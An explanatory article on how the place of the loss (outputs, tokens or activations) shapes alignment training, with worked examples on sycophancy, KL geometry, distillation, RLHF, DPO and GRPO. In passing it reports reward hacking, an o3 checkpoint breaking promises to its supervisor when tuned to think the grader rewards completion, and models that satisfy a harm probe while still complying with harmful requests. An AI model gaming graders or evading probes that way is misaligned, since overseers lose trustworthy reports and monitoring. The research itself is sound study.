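# Training on outputs, tokens or activations: how the place of the loss shapes what alignment training teaches

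## How a language model produces an answer, and where a loss can be attached

After a language model's first, general training on text, developers give it alignment training so that it follows instructions, answers honestly and refuses dangerous requests. This training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. To know which way to change them, developers need a loss, a number that gets smaller as the model gets closer to what they want. The *loss site* is the quantity they compute the loss from. An *output-level* loss depends only on a finished response or its outcome. A *token-level* loss depends on the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. An *activation-level* loss depends on numbers that arise inside the network before any text appears.

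### One question, from prompt to answer

A small example can show all three. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) uses the question "What is 2+2?", with the options (A) 5 and (B) 4, to illustrate sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. The *clean prompt* is the question alone. In the *wrapped prompt*, the user first says, "I like answer A, but what do you think?" A wrapped prompt can also contain a jailbreak, which is text designed to get a harmful request past the model's refusals.

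Software first cuts the prompt into tokens. A chat template then adds markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. This design is called the transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a *residual stream*, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its results. In each layer, attention heads assign weights to the current and earlier positions, gather information from them and add it to the vector at the current position. This is how the remark about answer A can affect the vectors at "2+2". The layer's feed-forward block, or MLP, then works on each position separately and adds a second result.

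The vector at one layer and one position is called an *activation*. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. In a model of that size, a 30-token prompt produces nearly four million residual-stream numbers before the first word of the answer.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The final position matters most here because attention runs only backwards, so no other position has access to the whole prompt. The software draws a token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If the model gives "A" and "B" a probability of one half each after the wrapped prompt, the same user will get the wrong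 answer about half the time.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. They generate these tokens by the same process as the answer, and later tokens attend to them. The chain of thought is an incomplete record of what influenced the model. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, read 1,040 responses in which a model had followed a misleading cue in the prompt. For most kinds of cue, the model never mentioned it in its reasoning. When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, GPT-3.5 mentioned it in 4 percent of cases.

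### How a loss changes the weights

The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the calculation on new examples. The calculation runs backwards from the point where the loss is attached, through everything that fed into it. A loss on the activation at layer 20 therefore has zero gradient for the weights of layer 21 and above, while a loss on the output tokens can change weights in every layer.

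Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt together with a good response and raises the probability of that response's tokens. It uses the same loss as the original training on text (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), except that developers usually mask the prompt so that the model is not trained to predict what users write. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that checks the answer, or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human preferences. Text is called *on-policy* if the current model has just produced it and *off-policy* if it was fixed beforehand by people or another model.

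Reinforcement learning has a wrinkle that blurs the line between outputs and tokens. Drawing a token is a jump, so no gradient can pass from the grader's score back through the sampled text. Policy-gradient methods get round this by multiplying the score by the gradient of the response's log-probability:

$$\text{update} \;\propto\; r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the score and $\theta$ the weights. Even an output-level reward therefore changes the weights through token probabilities. In the simplest version, a single number scales the update for every token in the response, whether the token belongs to a good step or a bad one.

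Left alone, such training can pull a model a long way from where it began. Developers often keep a frozen copy from before training, the *reference model*, and charge the new model for departing from it. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* between two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence between two models is zero when they assign the same probabilities, and it is not symmetric. If one model puts 90 percent on B and 10 percent on A while another puts 50 percent on each, the divergence is 0.37 when weighted by the first model's probabilities and 0.51 when weighted by the second's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which the reward arrives at the end of the response and the KL penalty is spread over its tokens, so one training run combines two loss sites.

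Developers can also restrict which weights training changes. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adapters. The method freezes an original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, so that an input $v$ gives $Wv + BAv$. A rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 65,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the adapter doesn't change the model's output when training begins, and developers can add $BA$ to $W$ after training, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes.

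Many concepts appear to vary along a *direction*, a line in activation space. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects such a concept from an activation $h$. The simplest kind computes $z = w \cdot h + b$ and checks whether $z$ is positive. Adding a *steering vector* to activations while the model runs strengthens or weakens a trait. The same vector can be used for both detecting and steering. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses vectors for personality traits to shift a model's layer-20 activations while it plays games about sharing money or cooperating, and also measures how far the model's activations already lie along those vectors.

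### Four losses for one question

Let $x$ be the clean prompt and $x'$ the wrapped prompt. A developer who wants the model to ignore the user's remark could train it with any of four losses.

The plainest is a score for the final choice. Let $r(y)$ be 1 if the response settles on (B) and 0 otherwise. The loss is the average score with its sign reversed:

$$L_{\text{choice}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

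The model may write anything at all on the way to (B).

For a token-level loss the developer needs a good response $y^*$, for instance the one the model itself gave to the clean prompt. Training raises the probability of its tokens after the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{token}} = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x',\, y^*_{<t})$$

If the response is the single token "B", the loss is 0.69 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 when it gives it a probability of 0.9. For a longer response, the loss includes a term for every token, so it depends on the response's tone and reasoning as well as its choice.

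The developer can instead compare activations. With $h_{l,t}$ for the activation at layer $l$ and position $t$, the loss is the average squared distance between the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt and the reference model's on the clean one:

$$L_{\text{act}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{l,t}\;\big\| h^{\theta}_{l,t}(x') - h^{\text{ref}}_{l,t}(x) \big\|^2$$

This formula does not include a response. Irpan and colleagues compute it only over the matching tokens at the end of the two prompts, here the question and its options, because training on all positions proved unstable.

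Finally, the developer can train a probe to recognise sycophancy and penalise its score on the tokens of the response. Following the form in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), where the probes detect harmfulness and dishonesty:

$$L_{\text{probe}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\;\max(0,\; 1 + w \cdot h_t + b)$$

The penalty is zero when the score is −1 or below. In that work the gradient runs through the probe into the model. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, instead use a probe to measure sycophancy in the activations of a reward model as that model grades a response. The final reward is $R - \lambda S$, the ordinary reward minus a multiple of the probe's score. For the model that writes the answers, this is an output-level reward even though it involves a probe, because the score depends only on the text.

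### Loss site, positions, edits and weights

The last example shows that descriptions of these methods are easy to confuse. "Training on activations" could mean that the loss is applied to activations, that someone alters activations while the model runs, or that training updates only certain layers. These are separate decisions, as is the choice of token positions.

| Method | What the loss measures | Positions | Activations edited at run time | Weights trained |
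|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token loss, Irpan and colleagues | Token probabilities | Response | None | Attention blocks |
| Activation loss, Irpan and colleagues | Residual stream, all layers | Shared end of the prompt | None | Attention blocks |
| MLP loss, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) | Values inside the MLP blocks, all layers | Tokens shared by both prompts | None | LoRA on attention |
| Probe loss, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Probe score at one or more layers | Response | None | LoRA |
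| Steering, *Persona Vectors in Games* | No loss | Response | Layer 20 | None |

The MLP loss is the clearest case of a loss computed in one part of the network while the trained weights sit in another. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam and colleagues measure the difference between clean and wrapped prompts inside the MLP blocks but freeze every MLP weight, so training can lower the loss only by changing what attention passes to those blocks. Switching off the adapter restores the original network, so they don't need a separate copy as the reference model. A developer can also do the reverse and learn an edit to activations using a loss computed only on the output text.

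The positions a loss covers matter because training can also change what the model writes at other positions. A loss on the final answer alone may alter the reasoning before it, an effect known as *spillover*. Lambert notes that in a conversation with several turns, developers may train on only the last assistant reply or on all of them.

### What else satisfies each loss

A model that ignores the remark and answers 4 for the right reasons would satisfy all four losses. But a different set of other models would also satisfy each loss. When the intended behaviour satisfies several losses, what else satisfies each of them?

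A model can score well on the training signal without doing what its designers wanted, which is called *reward hacking*. When the score depends on the final choice and the user in the training data always prefers the wrong option, a model can earn full marks by picking whatever the user rejects. Chua and colleagues prevented this by choosing the suggested option at random, so that it was sometimes correct. A model could also score well by working out what its grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that such a model behaves exactly like a well-meaning one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned copies of a model on invented documents about the grader's preferences. A late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety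 training, broke a promise to its supervisor 87 percent of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which the grader rewarded task completion, and 9 percent of the time after fine-tuning on documents in which it rewarded honesty.

The token loss constrains the text a model produces but not the internal computation behind it. When Irpan and colleagues trained the model Gemma 3 4B this way, sycophancy fell while the distance between its clean and wrapped activations grew. The remark changed the model's activations more than before, yet the model still produced the right tokens. The token and activation losses also share a weakness. If the target comes from the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt and that behaviour is wrong, training for consistency teaches the model to make the same mistake on wrapped prompts too.

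Matching activations on a wrapped prompt, which includes the user's remark, to those on the clean prompt doesn't stop response tokens from attending to the remark. Irpan and colleagues tested this matching without training by copying the clean prompt's activations over the wrapped prompt's while Gemma 2 2B ran. The model avoided sycophancy 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent. The researchers attributed the remaining failures to factual errors or to response tokens attending to the remark.

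I think minimizing the probe loss constrains the model's answer less than minimizing any of the other three losses.

Any activation on the right side of the probe's boundary satisfies the loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that when the probe stayed fixed during training, the loss reached zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests. Updating the probe as the model changed reduced the harm, but a probe does not specify what a good response looks like. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one model trained this way gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

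These models can all look alike on the training data, so experimenters need other measurements to tell them apart. The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial prompts that elicit the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses everything would have a rate of zero, so careful experimenters also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. *Monitorability* is how well an overseer can still detect a behaviour from the model's reasoning or activations, and it can decline even as the answers improve.

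## Why the same change is large in one space and invisible in another

Irpan and colleagues found that a token loss can make a model's answers to clean and wrapped prompts more alike while its activations on those prompts move further apart. This is possible because the step from activations to token probabilities magnifies some changes in the activations and discards others. A short calculation shows which changes are magnified and which are discarded.

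### From a shift in activations to a KL divergence

Let $h$ be the final-layer activation at one position, after any last normalisation. Write $w_i$ for the row of the unembedding matrix $W$ that belongs to token $i$, so that the token's score is $w_i \cdot h$. Its softmax probability is then

$$p_i = \exp\big(w_i \cdot h - A(h)\big), \qquad A(h) = \log \sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h)$$

The term $A(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Now shift the activation by a vector $d$. The log-probability of token $i$ rises by $w_i \cdot d$ and falls by $A(h+d) - A(h)$. The KL divergence is the average fall in log-probability, weighted by the original probabilities:

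$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_h\,\|\,p_{h+d}) = A(h+d) - A(h) - \bar w \cdot d, \qquad \bar w = \sum_i p_i w_i$$

Everything so far is exact. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) start from the same identity and argue that it defines when two final-layer vectors are close, rather than ordinary distance.

For a small $d$, expand $A(h+d)$ in powers of $d$. The slope of $A$ at $h$ is exactly $\bar w$, so the first-order term cancels against $\bar w \cdot d$. The second-order term remains:

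$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top G\, d, \qquad G = W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)W$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is a matrix with the token probabilities along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. $G$ is called the Fisher information matrix, and *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the full proof. The quantity $d^\top G\, d$ is the variance of the score changes $w_i \cdot d$ when tokens are drawn with probabilities $p$. If a shift raises every score by the same amount, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same. If it changes only the scores of very unlikely tokens, the variance is tiny.

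An activation loss uses the squared distance $\|d\|^2$, which is $d^\top I\, d$ with the identity matrix $I$ in place of $G$, so it weights every direction equally, whatever its effect on the tokens. A token loss on responses sampled from the reference model weights directions by $G$, because its average over those responses equals the KL divergence plus a constant.

### Two dimensions and three tokens

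Suppose that activations have two dimensions and the vocabulary has three tokens, with output rows $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,0)$. At $h = (0,0)$ all scores are zero and each token has a probability of one third. The average row is $(0,0)$, so

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A shift of $(0.3, 0)$ changes the three scores by 0.3, −0.3 and 0. The formula gives a KL divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.09 = 0.03$, and the squared distance is 0.09. A shift of $(0, 3)$ changes none of the scores, so the probabilities stay the same and the KL divergence is zero. Its squared distance is 9, a hundred times that of the first shift.

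| Start | Shift | Probabilities afterwards | KL divergence | $\tfrac{1}{2} d^\top G\, d$ | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.44, 0.24, 0.32 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.09 |
| (0, 0) | (0, 3) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 0.950, 0.002, 0.047 | 1.95 | 3.00 | 9 |
| (5, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.995, 0.00002, 0.005 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.09 |

The approximation fails for the large shift of $(3, 0)$, where it gives 3 and the true value is 1.95. *GIF* (2026), a paper on controlling information flow in language models, shows that the error for the KL divergence in the opposite direction is at most two thirds of the cube of the length of the vector of score changes. Halving a shift therefore cuts the quadratic term to a quarter and the bound to an eighth. The bound is conservative, and for the shift of $(0.3, 0)$ it is 0.05, while the actual error is below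 0.001.

In the last row, the model is almost certain of the first token before the shift, with a probability of 0.993. The squared distance is still 0.09, but the same shift of $(0.3, 0)$ produces about a hundredth of the KL divergence it produced from equal probabilities, because $G$ depends on $p$. A user's remark can therefore move a confident model's activations while adding almost nothing to the token loss.

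Park and colleagues show a practical problem with treating activation space as flat. They tried to make Gemma-3-4B switch from plain verbs such as "maintain" to third-person forms such as "maintains". Adding the probe's vector to the final-layer activation eventually worked, but along the way it gave considerable probability to unrelated words such as "to". A method that followed the geometry of the KL divergence moved probability directly from one verb form to the other.

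### Earlier layers and later positions

After the last layer, only the unembedding matrix uses the activation, so a shift of $(0, 3)$ there cannot affect the text. But if a monitor used a probe with weights $(0, 1)$ at that point, the shift would change the probe's score by 3.

Further down the network, later layers can turn an invisible shift into a visible one. Imagine that one layer remains and that it adds a tenth of the second coordinate to the first. A shift of $(0, 3)$ before this layer becomes $(0.3, 3)$ after it, and the KL divergence is 0.03 again. In general, let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes at an earlier layer alter the final activation. The earlier shift $d$ arrives as roughly $J d$, so

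$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top \big(J^\top G\, J\big)\, d$$

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) carries the same matrix back to the embedding of an input token. The layers in between are far from linear, but their curvature does not affect the second-order term, because the KL divergence is at its minimum at the unshifted point and so has zero slope there.

Wang and colleagues measured how far this matrix is from the identity in trained models. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the effective number of directions that mattered was between 2 and 17 percent of the total, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2 percent, or about eight of 4,096 directions. However, their approximation for these larger models kept only 50 directions. Most of the squared distance between two activations can therefore lie in directions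 that have very little effect on the next token.

To test whether the difference matters in practice, they also steered each model towards a different verb form, once with the proper matrix and once with the identity in its place, and compared the side effects at the same degree of success. With the identity, the median side effect on unrelated tokens, measured by KL divergence, was 1.3 times as large in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. The gap was not statistically significant in the deepest layers they tested in the two larger models.

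These figures cover only the next token, so they understate the effect an activation can have. Attention lets every later position draw on the activations at earlier positions, in all layers but the last. In the sycophancy example, the token after "2+2" is already part of the prompt, so the model's prediction at that position has no effect. But the activation there may hold the sum, or a trace of the user's preference, and the model may use either when it writes its answer a dozen tokens later. Measuring the full effect of a shift would require adding up its effects on the probabilities at every later response position.

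### What equality in one space implies about the others

Suppose a trained model reads the wrapped prompt and a reference model with the same unembedding matrix reads the clean one. If their final-layer activations are equal at every response position, whatever text the response contains so far, then their scores are equal and so are their token probabilities. The probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities. *Riemannian metrics for neural networks II* (2013) treats a distribution over whole sequences and a series of next-symbol distributions as equivalent descriptions of a network's output. Equal token probabilities therefore produce equal rates of correct answers, refusals and anything else a grader can determine from the text.

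$$\text{equal activations} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{equal token probabilities} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{equal outcome rates}$$

Neither arrow can be reversed. In the three-token example, the activations $(0.3, 0)$ and $(-0.3, 0)$ both give the third token a probability of 32 percent. If the third token is the correct answer, both activations yield the same success rate, even though the two wrong answers swap probabilities and the KL divergence between the token distributions is 0.12. Longer responses allow far more differences that leave the success rate unchanged, so a model that rejects whatever the user suggests can score as well as one that works out the sum.

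Equal token probabilities do not imply equal activations either, as the shift of $(0, 3)$ shows. That example is a little artificial because none of its output rows uses the second dimension. A real model usually has many more output rows than dimensions (in GPT-2 Small, about 50,000 rows and 768 dimensions), so a direction with exactly zero effect on the final scores is unusual. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that if two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities on all inputs, and one of them has embeddings and output rows that span the whole space, their final-layer representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

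But training never makes probabilities exactly equal, and the guarantee doesn't hold for nearly equal ones. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence and still have representations that no linear map relates. Their construction rearranges the clusters of activations, together with the output rows that belong to them, and then lengthens the rows. As the rows grow, both models put nearly all their probability on the same labels and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, but the activations don't move. Nielsen and colleagues also found markedly different representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

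Identical activations produce identical outputs, but activations that are only close can produce quite different outputs. If every output row in the three-token example were ten times as long, the shift of $(0.3, 0)$ would have a KL divergence of 1.95 instead of 0.03, while its squared distance would still be 0.09. A low activation loss therefore does not guarantee similar behaviour unless one also knows how strongly the rest of the network responds to the remaining error.

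### Matching at only some positions

The first implication requires equal activations at every response position, and activation losses seldom cover all of them. Matching the final-layer activation at the last position of the prompt fixes only the probabilities of the first response token. To produce the second token, the model's lower layers attend to earlier positions, and the lower-layer activations at those positions may still differ from the reference model's.

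An activation loss usually can't cover the whole prompt when the two prompts differ in length. "I like answer A" has no counterpart in the clean prompt to match it to, and response tokens can still attend to it. Training may also have changed the attention weights that process the response, in which case even identical prompt activations can lead to different text.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) found in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* that matching only the last prompt position lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 29 percentage points. The model also sometimes produced degenerate text, such as the same token repeated many times. When they matched positions in the response as well, the MMLU score fell by half a point.

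Even when the loss includes response positions, it covers only the particular responses in the training data. A loss computed along a stored answer constrains the model at each point in that answer, but the model may behave differently after an opening that it writes itself and that isn't in the data. Token losses on stored text have the same limitation.

### Where the differences between loss sites come from

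If training had unlimited prompts, applied the loss at every response position after every possible opening, and reduced that loss to zero, a token loss and an activation loss with the same reference model would produce identical text. A loss that matched the rates of particular outcomes would reproduce those rates, possibly with different text. If experiments still find that where the loss is applied changes how often a model refuses or flatters, the reasons must be limited data, partial coverage of positions and openings, or the path that optimisation takes.

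The path matters because the gradients of the two losses point in different directions from the start. Suppose the trained model's activation is $(0.3, 3)$ and its target is $(0,0)$. The gradient of the KL divergence is about $(0.2, 0)$, so a token loss corrects the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. That loss can reach zero while the squared distance is still 9, down from 9.09. The gradient of the squared distance is $(0.6, 6)$, nearly all of it along the second coordinate, so an activation loss could fall by 99 percent before the token probabilities changed at all.

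In a real network, a loss changes activations only by changing weights, which also changes the activations on every other prompt. Correcting a difference that has no effect on the model's outputs on the training prompts may be wasted effort, or may damage some other ability. It may also remove the trace of the user's opinion that would have changed the answer to a new question. A developer cannot predict from the geometry which of these will happen and has to run experiments to find out.

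Earlier work on knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate a "teacher", shows that training may not reach zero loss. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) found that students often gave noticeably different probabilities from their teachers, even when they had the capacity to match them perfectly. Difficulties in optimisation were a key cause, and the choice of data affected how close the match became. A closer match did not always make the student better on new data.

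### Outputs against hidden states in distillation

Distillation researchers had also been comparing outputs with activations for years, with conflicting results. In *A Closer Look at Knowledge Distillation with Features, Logits, and Gradients*, Hsu, Smith and colleagues (2022) blamed the conflict on studies that changed the loss formula along with the quantity matched. They derived the same quadratic approximation as above for image classifiers and used it to compare three methods on equal terms. The first matched the networks' internal features by plain squared distance, equivalent to replacing $G$ with the identity. The second weighted each feature by its squared gradient, a rough version of $G$ that keeps only the diagonal. The third matched the logits, the scores that go into the softmax.

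Hsu and colleagues compared plain features, weighted features and logits on 11 pairs of teacher and student networks with CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Weighted features beat plain features in 9 pairs, and logits beat both kinds of features in 9. The gaps were small. Averaged over the pairs, the students' accuracy was 73.4 percent with plain features, 73.8 percent with weighted features and 74.3 percent with logits. The researchers suggest that a small student wastes capacity when it copies features that have little effect on the teacher's answers.

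A second experiment produced a much wider gap, and it is closer to alignment training because a penalty kept the new model near the old one. A network learned five tasks drawn from CIFAR-10 in sequence, without access to earlier data. Average accuracy was 95.3 percent when the penalty applied to logits, 93.3 percent with weighted features and 77.4 percent with plain features. The penalty on plain features restricts the network even in directions that don't affect its old answers, which leaves it less freedom to learn the new task.

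Even within this work, the ranking did not hold when the student's last block had only 64 channels, and in 8 of the 11 pairs, combining logits with weighted features did better than logits alone.

Experiments with language models have not clearly favored either hidden states or logits as the place for the loss. Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026), in *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, trained students of 123 million and 735 million parameters from a 3.4-billion-parameter teacher, using the same computing budget for each method. Adding a loss on the middle layer to the usual loss on logits gave about the same results as logits alone. Matching the middle layer first and then the logits improved prediction of held-out text whenever the other settings were the same, but did not consistently improve results on downstream tests. *Enabling Performant and Flexible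 Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports a gain of 2 to 3 percent from adding hidden states to the logit loss, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and pruned copies of it as students. In *Token Distillation* (2025), where the task was to learn embeddings for new vocabulary items, the choice between hidden states and logits made no significant difference.

One later result does not fit the ranking that Hsu and colleagues found. Wolf and colleagues tested several consistency losses against a suffix attack, which appends adversarial text to a harmful request. Only matching activations at the last prompt position made the attack less successful on all three of their models. They call this "somewhat unexpected" given the 2022 findings. But Hsu and colleagues measured accuracy on images much like the training images, whereas Wolf and colleagues did not train on the suffix attack.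 Extra constraints on activations can hurt performance on inputs that resemble the training data and still help against attacks that training did not include.

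## Losses on whole outputs: preferences, rewards and verified results

Distillation depends on a teacher whose probabilities or activations a student can copy. Alignment training often has no such teacher, but it can still use an output-level loss, which needs only a judgement of the whole answer. People can usually tell which of two answers is better, and a program can check whether code passes its tests, even when nobody could write out the ideal answer token by token.

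### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such judgements into a training signal. OpenAI researchers used it to train a summarisation model in 2020 and InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. The process starts with a model that has learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning. The model writes two or more responses to each prompt, and people choose the one they prefer.

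To get from choices to scores, developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward gap of 1 means people prefer the first response 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. Developers train a reward model to minimise $-\log P$ over all the recorded choices. The reward model is usually a language model with a single vector, the reward head, in place of the unembedding matrix.

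In the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same number to every score for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so only differences between responses to the same prompt have meaning. The model can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. It also gives the same score gap of 1 whether everyone is somewhat unsure which response is better or 27 percent of people firmly prefer the lower-scored one.

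### Maximising the reward near a reference model

The last step trains the language model to earn high scores without moving far from the reference model. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the objective is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\,r(y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference model. To find the best possible $p$, define

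$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. When this expression replaces $r(y)$ in the objective, the terms with $p_{\text{ref}}$ cancel:

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the optimum is $p = p^*$. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

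Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and that their rewards are 0 and 1. The optimum depends strongly on $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | Factor $\exp(1/\beta)$ | New probability of the rarer response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.9996 |

These numbers don't depend on the reward being right. Training at $\beta = 0.25$ makes the rarer response the norm whether it is honest or is flattery that the reward model overrates. Even if the reward model reflects the judgements faithfully, a gap of 1 means that 27 percent of them favoured the lower-scoring response, and training at $\beta = 0.1$ almost eliminates that response.

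A low $\beta$ can also favour very rare responses. If the reference model produces an exploit once in a million attempts, and the exploit scores 1 while everything else scores 0, then at $\beta = 0.05$ the exploit's probability at the optimum is 99.8 percent. Only a response with a reference probability of exactly zero is unaffected by this multiplication. However, training may never reach the optimum, because it can reinforce the exploit only after sampling it.

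According to the formula, the optimum only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce. Research on reasoning fits this description fairly well. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can teach a model to match problems to different strategies from its pretraining data, and that improving a strategy sometimes contributes less than selecting the right one.

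### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, removes the separate reward model. It uses the expression for $r(y)$ above, with the model in training in place of $p^*$, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula. The term $\beta\log Z$ would require a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses and cancels. This leaves a loss on pairs:

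$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

The two-response example confirms the algebra. At $\beta = 0.5$, the rarer response's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.451, a log ratio of 1.51, and the other's falls from 0.9 to 0.549, a log ratio of −0.49. The log ratios differ by 2, and multiplying that difference by $\beta$ gives the reward gap of 1.

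DPO falls between the output level and the token level. People judge whole responses, but the loss is a formula in token probabilities and can be differentiated directly. Unlike supervised fine-tuning on a good response, DPO constrains only the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose two long responses each start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.01. The loss falls, although the preferred response is now half as likely as before. The probability that both responses lost has gone to others that nobody compared. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory, but a fixed set of pairs may provide little information about the text that the trained model writes.

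### Verified results

RLHF and DPO are still in use in 2026, but developers also use large and growing amounts of computing power for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the result of a mathematics or coding task. Oakland University's lecture page *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner* describes a typical sequence. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model the format of a reasoned answer. The second stage uses more than 100,000 problems with checkable answers and scores each response 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

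That recipe uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, 16 to 64 in the Oakland version, and GRPO compares each answer's score with the others in its group. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct answer a value of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

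### Why no gradient passes through the grader

Whether a score comes from a reward model or a unit test, it enters training in the same way. The expected score is a sum over all possible responses, and only the probabilities in it depend on the weights $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y)\,r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\,\big]$$

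The second step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. The result is an average over the model's own responses, so the software can estimate it from a sample. The reward only multiplies the gradient of the log-probability and is never differentiated, so the grader can be a person or a compiler. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one and the gradient of their sum is therefore zero. GRPO relies on this when it subtracts the group mean.

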